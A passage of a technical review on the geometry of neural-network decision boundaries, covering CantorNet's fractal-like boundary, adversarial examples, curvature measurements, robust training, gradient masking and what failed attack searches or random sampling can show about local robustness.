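Box counting shows that this boundary resembles a fractal at scales larger than about 3^(−k). For boxes of side 3^(−n), with n smaller than k, the dents lie in 2^n columns of boxes. In each column they reach through the upper half of the square, which is about 3^n/2 boxes high. The boundary therefore touches about 6^n/2 boxes, which corresponds to a dimension of ln 6 / ln 3, or about 1.631, the same as that of a Cantor set of vertical lines. Once the boxes are much smaller than 3^(−k), each contains at most a short stretch of straight wall, and the dimension drops to 1.

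CantorNet's boundary is therefore fractal-like only down to a scale of about 3^(−k). When ε is well above that scale, the share of inputs within ε of the boundary shrinks roughly as ε^0.369, as slowly as it does for the true Cantor boundary. When ε is well below it, the share is proportional to ε. Adding five neurons extends the fractal range by a factor of three.

### The CantorNet test case

The point (1/2, 3/4) lies in the inset for every k ≥ 2. The claim to test is that the label stays constant within ℓ∞ distance 0.2 of this point, which is the square with x from 0.3 to 0.7 and y from 0.55 to 0.95.

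The nearest dent on the left has its right-hand wall running from (1/3, 1) down to (1/3 − 3^(−k), 1/2). Reaching x = 1/3 takes a horizontal move of 1/6. Under ℓ∞ the point can rise by the same amount at no extra cost, and this helps because the dent is wider further up. After a move of r in both directions the point is at (1/2 − r, 3/4 + r), and it meets the wall when

3/4 + r = 1 − (3^k/2)(r − 1/6).

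The solution is

r = 1/6 + 1/(6(3^k + 2)),

and by symmetry the nearest dent on the right is equally far away. The radius is 2/11 at k = 2 and 5/29 at k = 3, and it approaches 1/6 from above.

The claim at distance 0.2 is therefore false at every depth from 2 up, with (0.3, 0.9) as a counterexample at each depth. A sends 0.3 to 0.1, 0.1 to 0.7, and 0.7 back to 0.1, so the curve at x = 0.3 always has height 0.55 or 0.85. Both are below 0.9, so the point is in the outset. This holds in exact arithmetic, but on a computer each application of A can triple a rounding error. The claim at distance 0.1 is true because the smaller square stays within the middle third, where every input is in the inset.

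### Measuring the folds

Lewandowski, Eghbalzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *On Space Folds of ReLU Neural Networks*, propose a number for how strongly a network folds its input space. They walk along a straight line between two inputs and record the on/off pattern of all neurons. The distance between two patterns is the number of neurons whose states differ. The folding value is

χ = 1 − (greatest distance from the starting pattern) / (total distance covered).

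If no neuron ever returns to an earlier state, the two distances are equal and χ is zero.

At k = 1, a walk across CantorNet passes through the left, middle and right thirds, and the neuron that computes A(x) is on, then off, then on again. The walk covers a total distance of 4 but is never more than 2 from its start, so χ = 1 − 2/4 = 1/2. In the first layer alone, no neuron switches back, so χ is 0. At k = 2, the reported values for a walk along the line y = 3/4 across the whole square are a greatest distance of 5 and a χ of about 0.7. If the output counts as one more unit, the total distance is 16, which gives χ = 1 − 5/16, or 0.69.

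They also trained networks on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, with 60 neurons divided into 2 to 10 layers. Folding increased with depth, with a correlation of 0.987. That figure comes from six architectures and one random seed, the best of the five they started with. Even with that seed, the deepest network reached only about 85% accuracy. Networks with 600 neurons had similar folding values, but 97% to 99% of their paths had some folding, against 35% to 44% in comparable networks with 60 neurons.

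This is weak evidence for fractal-like structure. A path counts as folded if even one neuron switches off and on again along it, which is much more likely with ten times as many neurons. In CantorNet, the folds line up so that each layer copies everything after it, and χ does not measure that alignment.

### Would training find such a function?

Hanin and Rolnick compared what networks can express with what they typically compute. They proved that, for random weights with well-behaved gradients and offsets, the average number of activation regions in a given volume of input space has an upper bound that depends on the number of neurons but not on depth. The count is roughly the number of neurons along a line and about half the square of that number in a plane. A typical network with 100 neurons therefore has about 5,000 regions in the plane, and a two-class boundary normally has at most one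 segment in each. CantorNet with 100 neurons (k = 20) has a boundary with about 1.6 million segments.

Training had little effect on the number of regions in their experiments. On MNIST, the number fell slightly at first and then recovered. They also trained networks of three 32-neuron layers to memorize random labels for random points in the plane, a task for which more regions should help. The number of regions grew by at most a small factor, and training essentially failed when the networks had the most points to memorize.

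The folding constructions are also fragile. When Hanin and Rolnick added random noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 to the sawtooth network's weights and offsets, most of the teeth disappeared. In CantorNet, an error in one copy of A can triple at each later copy.

Hanin and Rolnick's theorem is compatible with an earlier result that seems to conflict with it. *Exponential expressivity in deep neural networks through transient chaos* (Poole, Lahiri and colleagues, 2016) studied very wide networks with random weights and found that a curve passed through the layers can become exponentially more bent with depth. This happens in what the paper calls the chaotic phase, where each layer stretches the squared length of a small perturbation by an average factor above 1. For ReLUs under the usual initialization, which Hanin and Rolnick used, that factor is exactly 1, because the weights double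 the squared length and half of the neurons are off. Their theorem also assumes bounded gradients. The simulations in the 2016 paper used untrained tanh networks, whose boundaries are normally smooth at small enough scales.

In *Is Deeper Better only when Shallow is Good?*, Malach and Shalev-Shwartz (2019) labelled points inside the level-n approximation of a fractal as positive and points outside it as negative. For the Cantor set, a network of width 10 and depth 2n + 1 can separate the two without error, provided there is a small margin around the edges. Whether training finds such a network depends on where the negative examples lie. In the "fine" version, all the negative examples come from the gaps that open at the last step, n. For a large enough n, a randomly initialized network then very probably has an average gradient of exactly zero and an error of 1/2, so gradient descent cannot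 improve it.

The intervals left after many steps have almost no total length, so the points where random neurons switch almost certainly miss them, and the network is linear on each interval. Within each interval, the negative examples lie in the middle and the positive ones lie symmetrically on both sides, so their effects on the gradient cancel.

For a network of t layers and width w, the theorem requires n to exceed ln(4tw²/δ)/ln(3/2), where δ is the allowed probability that the conclusion fails. With five layers of width 100 and δ = 1%, n must exceed 41. Intervals at that level are about 10^(−20) long, too short for double-precision numbers to resolve over most of the unit interval. The theorem therefore applies to extreme cases, and the experiments are more informative about practical ones. On a two-dimensional Cantor pattern of level 5, five-layer networks came close to zero error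 when the negative examples were spread evenly over the levels, but did far worse when the examples were concentrated at the finest levels.

CantorNet's labels are fine in this sense, since all the dents in its boundary belong to step k. If training inputs were drawn evenly from the square, learning the dents would also improve accuracy very little. At k = 10, a network that labels every point "inset" is already right 99.1% of the time.

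Later work has mostly confirmed that ordinary training leaves this capacity unused. Milkert, Hyde and Laine (2023), in *Compelling ReLU Networks to Exhibit Exponentially Many Linear Regions at Initialization*, avoided this by adding a first phase of training that adjusts the positions of the triangles' peaks instead of the raw weights. During this phase, a network of depth d and width 4 keeps 2^d regions wherever the peaks are. On simple one-dimensional convex functions, its errors were orders of magnitude smaller than those of ordinary networks of the same size. But many settings of such a network produce a fractal curve, which would predict new points badly if the data came from a smooth curve. Milkert and colleagues therefore tied the triangles' heights to the positions of their peaks so that the output approaches a smooth function.

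Qi and colleagues trained three-layer networks to reproduce one-dimensional functions with a known number of linear pieces. Their bound allows 16 pieces with as few as 5 neurons, but the trained networks needed 144, and no network with up to 192 neurons reproduced the functions with 24 or 32 pieces. These thresholds are rough, since each size had only three runs and the 12-piece functions took fewer neurons than the 8-piece ones. In a second experiment, they trained networks with 96 neurons on randomly labeled points in the plane. With 500 points, the number of regions grew from about 1,150 to 4,200. With 10,000 points, it fell to about 40 and the network formed no useful boundary. Hanin and Rolnick had seen the same failure on their hardest memorization task.

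Region counts give only an upper limit on how ragged a boundary can be, because most regions may not contain any of it. In *Exact Count of Boundary Pieces of ReLU Classifiers*, Piwek, Klukowski and Hu (2023) counted the pieces of the boundary itself and found that during training their number was largely independent of the total number of regions. In one two-dimensional example, ordinary training produced a boundary with 491 pieces, while adversarial training, which also trains on perturbed inputs chosen to fool the network, produced one with 254.

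## What do the boundaries of trained networks look like?

Ordinary training rarely produces boundaries as ragged as the network could represent, but this doesn't tell us what the boundary looks like near real data. Researchers have disagreed about that since they first found adversarial examples in neural networks. In 2013, Szegedy and colleagues found that their networks classified unseen images well, yet nearly every image had an adversarial example close by. To explain how both could be true, they suggested that adversarial examples are extremely rare but dense, like the rational numbers.

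A year later, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy himself proposed that adversarial examples fill broad, connected regions because networks behave almost linearly. Suppose a score is a weighted sum of 3,072 numbers (a colour image of 32 by 32 pixels), and every weight has magnitude m. An attacker who changes each number by ε in the direction that lowers the score lowers it by 3,072εm in total. Random changes of the same size mostly cancel and typically shift the score by about √3,072 · εm, which is about 55 times less. Random noise therefore rarely changes the label, although a chosen perturbation of the same size easily can. In this linear example, the inputs with the other label fill the whole region beyond a flat boundary, so adversarial examples can exist without scattered pockets.

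### Pockets or broad regions

The comparison with the rational numbers can't be literally true of a network with continuous scores. If another class has a strictly higher score at some input, it also has the higher score throughout a small ball around that input, and the rational numbers don't fill any such ball. A weaker version could still be true, in which the other class occupies many tiny pockets close to every ordinary input.

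Several kinds of evidence have turned opinion against the idea that adversarial examples lie in small, unrelated pockets around each image. *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries* (Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues, 2026) recounts that adversarial examples often stayed adversarial when researchers added random perturbations to them. *Optimism in the Face of Adversity* (Ortiz-Jiménez, Modas and colleagues, 2020) points out that attacks that simply follow the slope of the scores usually succeed. That would be hard to explain if the pockets were small and unrelated. The shortest perturbations for different images also point in similar directions, and the same perturbation can fool a network on most images.

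Burfitt and colleagues report that Fawzi and colleagues found in 2018 that the boundary is flat in almost all directions near adversarial examples close to the data. According to Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues, the boundary curves strongly in a few directions, which are largely the same for different images. Random noise lies almost entirely in the flat directions, where a network responds much as a linear classifier would.

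"Flat" and "smooth" depend on scale here. The review calls a ReLU network approximately smooth only at scales somewhat larger than its linear pieces.

### Fifty directions from each image

Most earlier measurements followed the boundary in one or two directions at a time. Paiton and colleagues asked how many perpendicular directions lead from an image to a nearby boundary. They took 100 test images from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, with ten images per class. The networks classified all of them correctly. For each image, the procedure was as follows:

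1. An optimizer looks for the shortest perturbation that changes the label while keeping every pixel value in range.
2. It then looks for the shortest one at right angles to the first, then at right angles to the first two, and so on up to 50.
3. In the subspace that the perturbations found so far span, the researchers draw 100 random directions.
4. Along each direction, a binary search finds a change of label. It repeatedly tests the midpoint between an input with the original label and one with a different label, and keeps the half whose ends still differ.

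The experiments used two architectures, ResNet-50 and the larger WideResNet-70-16, and measured all distances in ℓ2. One copy of each network was trained normally and the other adversarially, with perturbations of length 0.5.

Tramèr and colleagues had earlier counted perpendicular directions, but they clipped out-of-range pixel values after constructing the perturbations, which changes the angles between them. Paiton and colleagues checked this on 100 MNIST images and found that no pair of directions was still exactly perpendicular.

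Their own optimizer found all 50 directions for every CIFAR-10 image. The distance to the boundary grew most over the first few directions and slowly after that. The table shows how many of the 100 images had changed label by each length, calculated from the accuracies reported for ResNet-50. For comparison, opposite corners of the space of possible images are about 55 apart.

| Length of perturbation | Ordinary training, 1st direction | Ordinary training, 10th direction | Adversarial training, 1st direction | Adversarial training, 10th direction |
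|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 46 | 12 | 5 | 0 |
| 0.25 | 98 | 89 | 12 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 100 | 100 | 28 | 4 |
| 1 | 100 | 100 | 60 | 19 |
| 2 | 100 | 100 | 97 | 81 |

In the ordinary network, even the tenth direction reached another class within a distance of 0.25 for 89 images. The distance to the boundary usually changed gradually between the 50 directions, although in some cross-sections the boundary was much farther away. Architecture made little difference compared with the type of training.

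Paiton and colleagues conclude that adversarial examples occupy large, continuous regions and are neither isolated nor the result of sharp spikes in the boundary. They call these regions "dense", but Szegedy and colleagues had used that word in its mathematical sense, in which a dense set can have zero volume.

The results also limit how literally one can take "nearly linear". The shortest perturbation to a flat boundary is perpendicular to it, so every direction at right angles to that perturbation runs parallel to the boundary and never crosses it. An exactly linear classifier with ten classes has at most nine flat boundaries around each class, so an exact search without pixel limits would find at most nine directions. An inexact search could find more, so finding 50 directions suggests, but doesn't prove, that the boundary bends around the image.

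The distances in the random directions are probably too short on average, because Paiton and colleagues left out boundary points outside the permitted pixel range, and a distant crossing is more likely to be out of range than a close one. This removed up to 60% of the sampled directions for the ordinary network and up to 40% for the adversarially trained one. The problem was worse on MNIST, where 90% of the crossings for the ordinary network were out of range with only six directions, and the optimizer found fewer than 30 directions for more than 95% of images. Even on CIFAR-10, the "large" subspace has only 50 of 3,072 dimensions, and the boundary is far away in most random directions from an image.

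### How sharply the boundary bends

A smooth surface in n dimensions has n − 1 principal curvatures at each point, which measure how sharply it bends in n − 1 perpendicular directions. They are all zero on a flat surface and all 1/r on a sphere of radius r. Paiton and colleagues measured these curvatures on ResNet-50 at boundary points near 50 images, with ten adversarial directions per image. Because the calculation requires second derivatives, they retrained the networks with ELUs, a smoother alternative to ReLUs.

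Here, curvature is positive where the boundary bends around the image and negative where it bends away. Every boundary point had curvature of both signs. Curvature was higher near adversarial examples than at boundary points between two test images, and higher in the adversarial subspaces than in random ones. This agrees with the earlier picture of a boundary that is flat in most directions and curved in a few. In the network with ordinary training, the average curvature near images tended to be negative.

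The choice of points may explain part of that last result. If the boundary bends around an image at the boundary point nearest the image, the radius of the bend can't be smaller than the distance between them, or some other boundary point would be nearer. A boundary that bends away has no such limit, so looking for nearest points excludes sharp positive curvature but not sharp negative curvature.

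Paiton and colleagues also argue that earlier curvature formulas were wrong, based on tests on spheres of known radius. But the formula that Poole and colleagues used in 2016 is correct once you remove an extra zero, which belongs to the direction perpendicular to the surface. On a sphere of radius 0.1, where every principal curvature is 10, the formula's average error was 5 in two dimensions, 2 in five and 1 in ten. Averaging n − 1 correct values with one zero in n dimensions gives exactly these errors.

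### How much boundary lies near the data

Burfitt and colleagues estimated how much boundary a region contains from the volume of the tube of points within ε of it. They drew 100,000 random points in the region and moved each by at most ε in ℓ∞ with the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), an attack that takes a single step along the signs of the gradient. The proportion of points that changed label is a lower bound on the proportion within ε of the boundary, since the attack can miss a boundary that is within reach. They did this in small cubes around training images and in cubes around boundary points between images of different classes.

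They trained networks to classify images from MNIST, CIFAR-10 and Fashion-MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing. For each dataset, they varied the rate of dropout, which randomly switches off units during training, from 0 to 0.5 and trained ten networks at each rate.

In convolutional networks, the type designed for images, the boundary volume around training images was lowest at or just before the dropout rate with the best test accuracy, but the volume between classes generally rose with dropout. These results don't fully support the abstract's claim that boundary volume is "inversely proportional" to accuracy in these networks. In fully connected networks, no pattern held across the datasets. On Fashion-MNIST, for example, the volume around training images fell steadily as dropout increased, and accuracy was best where the volume between classes was largest.

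FGSM takes ℓ∞ steps, but the tube formula uses ℓ2 distance. Burfitt and colleagues therefore prove that, in high dimensions, the ratio of ℓ2 to ℓ∞ distance to a random flat boundary is almost constant. They put this ratio at about 0.8, which can't be right because the ℓ2 distance is never smaller than the ℓ∞ distance. Their proof takes the ℓ∞ distance from the origin to the point (1, …, 1)/√n to be 1, but it is 1/√n. Correcting this multiplies the ratio by √n, which makes it about 44 for CIFAR-10. The error doesn't affect comparisons between networks with the same input size.

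Measuring the tube around a boundary at several values of ε could show whether the boundary is fractal-like, because the volume of the tube around a fractal-like boundary shrinks more slowly than ε. For MNIST, the measured volume around training images grew faster than ε. Burfitt and colleagues attribute this to curvature, but a flat boundary can produce the same effect. Random points from a high-dimensional cube have a bell-shaped distribution along a typical direction. If a flat boundary crosses the tail of that distribution, a wider tube reaches into a region where the points are denser. For a boundary three standard deviations from the centre, doubling ε from 0.0015 to 0.003 would multiply the number of points in the tube by about 2.7. This effect could also hide the slower growth of the tube around a fractal-like boundary.

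At larger ε, the volume between classes grew slightly less than proportionally to ε. Burfitt and colleagues attribute this to FGSM missing more of the boundary at longer range. A fractal-like boundary would also slow the growth, so telling the two explanations apart would require a stronger attack.

### What these measurements can miss

Both sets of measurements assume that the boundary is smooth, or at least made up of smooth pieces. This is reasonable at small enough scales for networks with finitely many units, but the boundary could still look like a fractal at larger scales.

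The decision boundary of CantorNet at depth 5 is ragged, but it consists of straight walls and floors, so its curvature is zero everywhere except at the corners. Curvature alone would therefore not distinguish it from a flat boundary.

A binary search can also miss the first crossing on a line and settle on a later one. Suppose it runs straight left from the test point (1/2, 3/4) to (1/162, 3/4), which has the label outset. The label changes 15 times along this line. The search first tests the midpoint, at x = 0.253, which is outset. It then tests x = 0.377 and x = 0.315, which are both inset, and eventually settles on the crossing at x = 0.257, a distance of 0.243 from the start. It has skipped two complete dents, because the first crossing is at x = 0.331, only 0.169 from the start.

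At depth 10, less than 1% of the square is outset, so the far end of a line usually has the same label as the test point. A binary search for the boundary needs endpoints with different labels, so it usually cannot start, even if the line crosses hundreds of dents.

The measurements on real networks could miss similar structures. A hundred random directions would often miss a sliver of another class that occupies less than 1% of directions, and averages over many images could hide a few images with very irregular surroundings. Neither study covers the boundary far from the data in detail.

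A binary search can miss boundary crossings closer to the image, but it always ends at a real change of label, so the distance it finds is never less than the robust radius. Missed crossings therefore don't weaken the finding that the boundary is close to most images in many directions, since they would only bring the boundary closer. The finding that the boundary is smooth is less secure, because missed crossings could contradict it.

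### Reports of irregular boundaries

Some researchers describe irregular boundaries. In *Network dynamics-based framework for understanding deep neural networks*, Lin, Feng and colleagues (2026) added random noise to 20 digit images from MNIST and recorded how a 23-layer network classified the results. To plot the results, they reduced each image's 784 pixel values to three coordinates. Nearly all the noisy versions close to an original image kept its label, but a growing share of those further away had other labels. Lin and colleagues call the resulting mixture "fractal-like".

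A flat boundary could produce a similar picture. If the direction across the boundary is not among the three plotted coordinates, noisy images from both sides land in the same places on the plot, and their labels look thoroughly mixed. Paiton and colleagues avoid projections for this reason and instead show flat slices through the input space, which preserve distances. Showing that the mixture is fractal would require measuring the uncertainty exponent in the full 784 dimensions.

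Zhao, Nguyen and Grover gave large language models labelled points in the plane as examples in a prompt, and asked them to label further points. They reported in 2024 that the boundaries were often irregular and non-smooth, even when a straight line could separate the two classes. This evidence is clearer than a projection of a higher-dimensional boundary, because the inputs have only two dimensions. But the models read coordinates as text, in which close numbers such as "1.99" and "2.01" can begin with different digits, so the result may not carry over to networks that take numbers directly as inputs. A map of labels on a grid also can't show whether the boundary is irregular at scales smaller than the grid spacing.

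### Does robust training smooth the boundary?

In theory, training against perturbations should favour a shorter boundary. For two classes, let A be the set of inputs to which a classifier gives label 1. Its ordinary risk is the probability of an error on a random input, and its adversarial risk at ε is the probability that some point closer than ε to the input has a label other than the input's true one. Bungert, García Trillos and Murray (2022), in *The Geometry of Adversarial Training in Binary Classification*, prove that

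adversarial risk = ordinary risk + ε · Per_ε(A).

Here ε · Per_ε(A) is the probability that a random input is classified correctly but lies less than ε from the other side of the boundary. Per_ε resembles a length because it is the probability of falling in a strip around the boundary, divided by the strip's width. It is a nonlocal perimeter because it depends on everything up to ε from the boundary.

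The proof works one input at a time. If an input with true label 0 has an adversarial error, then some point less than ε away from it lies in A. The input is then either in A, which is an ordinary error, or outside A but less than ε from A. The same holds for label 1 with A and its complement swapped, and adding the probabilities gives the formula. The argument does not require a smooth boundary.

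Suppose, for example, that inputs are drawn uniformly from the interval from 0 to 1, and the true labels agree everywhere with the classifier whose boundary is the middle-thirds Cantor set. The ordinary risk is then zero, and the perimeter is the share of inputs within ε of the boundary, divided by ε. This perimeter is 126 when ε is about 0.002 and 4,094 when ε is about 0.0000085. For a correct classifier with a single boundary point in the middle, it is 2 at both values of ε.

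Bungert and colleagues also prove that in Euclidean space, for every ε above zero, at least one classifier with the lowest possible adversarial risk has a smooth boundary, meaning one that is locally the graph of a function with a continuous slope. This holds even if the best ordinary classifiers all have irregular boundaries. But training may not find a classifier that is optimal among all possible ones, and other equally good classifiers may have less smooth boundaries.

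Parts of the boundary with no data within ε add nothing to the perimeter, however long they are. Robust training should therefore simplify the boundary mainly near the data. Paiton and colleagues found this on CIFAR-10, where adversarial training flattened the boundary everywhere they measured it, but more strongly near images than between them. Their adversarially trained MNIST network had more curvature in the adversarial subspaces than the CIFAR-10 one, so the size of the effect depends on the dataset. Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues report that penalizing curvature directly during training can give about as much robustness as adversarial training. They also caution that how easily an attacker can change the label depends on the distance to the boundary, not on its shape.

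A network can have flatter boundaries than another and still have more classes near an image. Paiton and colleagues found that adversarial training of ResNet-50 increased the variety of labels around an image for eight of the ten CIFAR-10 classes. With the larger network, the variety increased for six classes.

*Comparing Complexities of Decision Boundaries for Robust Training* (Kienitz, Komendantskaya and Lones) seems to reach the opposite conclusion, that robust networks have more complex boundaries, meaning boundaries with more flat pieces. A small example shows why robustness might need more pieces. Suppose one point with label A is at (0, 0) and two points with label B are at (−3, 1) and (3, 1). The straight line y = 1/2 separates them. If each label must also hold within distance 1.5 of its point, then (0, 1) must have label A. But (0, 1) is halfway between the two B points, so no straight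 line can have it on one side and both B points on the other, and the boundary has to bend.

Kienitz and colleagues looked for the same situation in real data. For each image, they took as many nearest neighbours from another class as there are input dimensions, then found the weighted average of those neighbours closest to the image. In CIFAR-10, the closest of these averages was 0.578 from its image. The two closest images with different labels were 2.751 apart, which would suggest that every image could keep its label up to half that distance, or 1.375, but 132 of the averages were closer to their image than that. In MNIST and Fashion-MNIST they found none, so the argument gives no reason to expect more complex boundaries there.

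They then tested thirteen robust networks on the 132 points, along with ordinarily retrained copies of the same architectures. In the four pairs they report in the main text, the robust networks gave the point the original image's label in 79% to 94% of cases, and the ordinary networks did so in 50% to 62%. They infer from this that the robust boundaries have more pieces.

This evidence is indirect and comes from only 132 points, most of which are blurred images without a recognizable object. The inference also requires each network to label the neighbours correctly. If a network gives some of them the original image's label, the boundary may not need an extra bend. In the two-dimensional example where Piwek and colleagues counted the pieces directly, adversarial training roughly halved their number.

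Even if Kienitz and colleagues are right about the number of pieces, their result is compatible with that of Paiton and colleagues, because a robust boundary could have more pieces and gentler bends. A regular polygon with 100 sides, for example, turns by only 3.6 degrees at each corner, compared with 90 for a square. In the three-point example, a smooth arc around the A point would be robust enough. Ordinary training could produce the straight line, but it could also produce a boundary with many sharp turns, since its objective doesn't penalize them.

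The Lamarr Institute's *Robust or vulnerable*, a post by two researchers about their own method, challenges flattening more directly. Georgiev, Franken and Mukherjee imagined the boundary giving off heat. They simulated the heat with particles moving randomly away from a training image and counted how many hit the boundary. The benchmark is a flat boundary. A particle that reaches one is equally likely to finish on either side, so twice as many particles touch it as finish beyond it. If the other class forms a thin spike, many particles may touch the boundary while few finish inside the spike. The researchers concluded that robust networks also have locally sharp and jagged boundaries.

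Part of the disagreement may come from the methods testing different directions. Random particles mostly move in random directions, whereas Paiton and colleagues measured curvature mainly in the directions where the boundary is closest. When they used random subspaces instead, they found a smaller difference between ordinary and adversarially trained networks.

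## What does it show when a search finds no change of label?

The most direct way to test a local robustness claim is to search the ball for an input with a different label. If the search finds one at distance d, the robust radius is at most d, whatever the shape of the boundary, and anyone can confirm this by running the classifier on that input. If it finds no such input, the claim may still be false. Goodfellow (2018), in *Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size*, points out that an attack gives an upper bound on the perturbation needed to fool a model, while a security guarantee needs a lower bound.

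A failed search can still count as evidence. How much it counts depends on how the search picks its points.

### Following the slope

The standard gradient attack is projected gradient descent (PGD), which Madry and colleagues proposed in 2017 for training robust networks. It keeps a perturbation δ and updates it repeatedly:

δ ← clip(δ + α · sign(∇L(x + δ)), −ε, ε)

Here L is the loss, which is large when the network gives the correct class a low probability, and ∇L is its gradient with respect to the input. Each step moves every coordinate by α in the direction that raises the loss. Clipping then returns any coordinate that has left the ℓ∞ ball to the nearest value inside it. The attack usually takes ten or more steps and can start from x or from random points in the ball.

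On a flat boundary, PGD finds a change of label whenever the ball contains one. In the linear example, the score for A rises with both coordinates, so the attack lowers both from (2, 1). With ε = 0.72 it ends at (1.28, 0.28), where 3x₁ + 4x₂ is 4.96, just below 5, so the label is B. The slope is the same everywhere, so the attack always reaches the corner of the ball where the score for A is lowest. If that corner has label A, so does the rest of the ball.

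PGD fails to find a counterexample in the CantorNet test case, although the ball contains one at (0.3, 0.9). The network's output is y − A^(k)(x)/2 − 1/2, which is positive on the outset, so PGD moves in the direction that increases it. But A^(k) is constant on the middle third, so at (1/2, 3/4) the output has slope 1 in y and slope 0 in x. With a step size of 0.02, PGD reaches y = 0.95 in ten steps and stays there. The output rises from −0.25 to −0.05 and never becomes positive.

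Random starting points hardly help. At k = 10, about 98.7% of them have no dent at their x-coordinate, so the attack moves straight up and fails. Each start therefore has at most a 1.3% chance of success, compared with 0.87% for a single random draw with no attack. Starting on the wall of a dent doesn't help much either. The slope there is about 29,500, but the wall is only 0.000017 wide, so a step of 0.02 jumps far past the dent.

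### When the slope is no guide

Researchers call this problem gradient masking. Goodfellow defines it as a defence that breaks attacks by making the gradient useless, for example too small, too noisy or pointing in the wrong direction. It can arise unintentionally. *Measuring the False Sense of Security* (2022) stresses that the adversarial perturbation still exists, and treats masking as a matter of degree.

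Rounding can make a network's scores flat. In networks that read paper ballots, *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025) traced zero gradients to the limits of floating-point numbers. After training, the networks often gave one class a probability of exactly 1, so a gradient attack had no slope to follow. Using a modified loss solved this problem.

*Keep It Real* (2025) examined defences that compress and decompress an image before classifying it, and found a spiky, irregular loss in one of them. For another, the researchers replaced the gradient with random noise and the defence looked about as robust as before, so the original gradient had evidently helped the attack little.

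Whether a search finds a change of label can depend on the attack. *PRBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compared many ways of training networks, including training on the random perturbations that gave the network the highest losses. One CIFAR-10 network trained this way kept the correct label for 33% of the test images under 20 steps of PGD, but for none under an attack based on a different loss, devised by Carlini and Wagner.

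Some checks can expose a failing attack. A larger ball contains every counterexample in a smaller one, so an attack that succeeds less often at a larger ε must be missing some. This happened with one network in the ballot study. Another check is to enlarge the ball until it must contain other classes. On CantorNet, a ball of radius 0.5 around (1/2, 3/4) covers every dent in the square. PGD still ends at a point labelled inset, (1/2, 1), which is clear evidence that the attack doesn't work.

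Another common check is to compare PGD with an attack that uses no gradients. *Adversarial Robustness of Kernel Machines* (2026) used SPSA, which estimates the slope from differences in the output between nearby points. SPSA has less information than PGD, so if it does better, PGD's gradients must have been misleading. SPSA did better on one classifier. Its weaker results on the others don't rule out gradient masking, although the study took them as confirmation that there was none. SPSA shifted inputs by at most 0.001 to estimate the slope, and in CantorNet shifts of that size around (1/2, 3/4) reveal no slope in x either. Both attacks would fail there, so comparing them would not reveal the masking.

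An attacker who can't see inside the network has to learn about the boundary one query at a time. *Query Complexity of Adversarial Attacks* (2020) gives a lower bound on the number of queries such an attacker needs, in terms of the entropy, or unpredictability, of the decision boundary. If the boundary is hard to predict, a failed search with few queries is therefore weak evidence that no change of label exists.

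More steps, more starting points and better losses can lower an attack's upper bound on the radius, but they can't produce a lower bound. In *Robustness Distributions in Neural Network Verification*, Bosman, Berger and colleagues used complete verifiers to find the radius at each input because attacks generally can't guarantee finding the smallest perturbation.

### What random samples rule out

Random sampling can search the ball without using the slope. If a fraction p of the ball has a different label, n independent draws all miss it with probability (1 − p)^n. This probability is 5% when p is about 3/n, because ln 0.05 is about −3. If 1,000 draws find no change of label, we can say with 95% confidence that at most 0.3% of the ball has a different label.

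This bound doesn't depend on the boundary's shape or the number of input coordinates. The number of coordinates still matters because counterexamples can become much rarer as it grows, and Scher and Trügler consider their own sampling method suitable only for inputs with few coordinates.

The bound applies only to the distribution that produced the samples, and it never reaches zero. Any remaining share, however small, can include a counterexample close to x.

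In the CantorNet test case, the ball extends slightly beyond the middle third on both sides. About a tenth of all dents lie between 0.3 and 1/3, and another tenth lie between 2/3 and 0.7. Together, these are 0.1 · 2^k dents, each 2 · 3^(−k) wide on average and 0.4 high inside the ball. Dividing their total area by the ball's area of 0.16 shows that they cover about (1/2)(2/3)^k of the ball.

| k | Neurons | Share of ball labelled outset | Draws for a 95% chance of a hit | ℓ∞ radius |
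|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 50 | 0.87% | 350 | 0.1667 |
| 20 | 100 | 0.015% | 20,000 | 0.1667 |
| 30 | 150 | 0.00026% | 1.15 million | 0.1667 |

Every five extra neurons increase the number of draws needed by half but barely change the radius. If everything to the left of x = 1/3 had a different label instead, the radius would still be 1/6, but 35 draws would be enough.

### Smooth boundaries in many dimensions

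Random sampling finds a flat boundary easily in two dimensions, but not in thousands. Suppose a flat boundary lies at Euclidean distance r from an image with 3,072 numbers, and we add Gaussian noise with a typical length of 5r. The noise spreads over all directions, so its component towards the boundary has a standard deviation of only 5r/√3,072, or about 0.09r. To cross the boundary, that component must exceed r, which is about 11 standard deviations and has a probability of about 10^(−28).

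Sutton, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *How adversarial attacks can disrupt seemingly stable accurate classifiers*, prove a similar result for perturbations drawn uniformly from a ball of radius δ. In n dimensions, the probability of crossing a flat boundary at distance ε is at most

(1/2)(1 − ε²/δ²)^(n/2).

They then compared attacks with random noise on real images. For CIFAR-10, they trained a separate network for each of the 45 pairs of classes. Their attack computed the gradient once and tried 256 lengths in that direction, up to a Euclidean length of 5. It changed the label of about 90% of the correctly classified test images. For each of those images, they drew 2,000 random perturbations from balls whose radius was a multiple of the attack's length, and counted the image as fooled if any perturbation changed its label. The table compares their results with what the formula allows.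 The percentages are medians over nine of the pairs.

| Radius of the noise ball, relative to the attack | Attackable test images fooled | Highest possible chance of a hit in 2,000 draws, flat boundary |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.17% | 10^(−189) |
| 5 | 2.57% | 6 · 10^(−25) |
| 10 | 40.57% | 0.02% |

Searching with noise at twice the attack's length found no change of label in more than 99.8% of the images known to have one nearby. On ImageNet, a collection of much larger photographs, noise at ten times the attack's length changed the label of only 2.5% of the attackable images for one network and 1.4% for another.

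Random noise still fooled far more images than it would if the boundary were flat and at the attack's distance. The simplest explanation is that the boundary is closer than that, because the attack tested only one direction. If a flat boundary lay at 61% of the attack's length, noise ten times as long as the attack would cross it about half of the time. For noise five times as long as the attack to cross it equally often, the boundary would have to lie at 31% of the attack's length.

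In 25 of the 45 pairs, a few test images changed label under random noise no longer than the attack's perturbation, which shows that the boundary was closer to those images than the attack had found. The attack also tried lengths about 0.02 apart, so it could greatly overstate a very small radius.

The boundary may also bend around the image, which would put more of the ball on the other side. The experiment can't distinguish this from a closer boundary. Extra flat pieces at the same distance would explain much less, because fifty of them would raise the chance at most fifty times, to 1% in the last row of the table and to practically nothing in the others.

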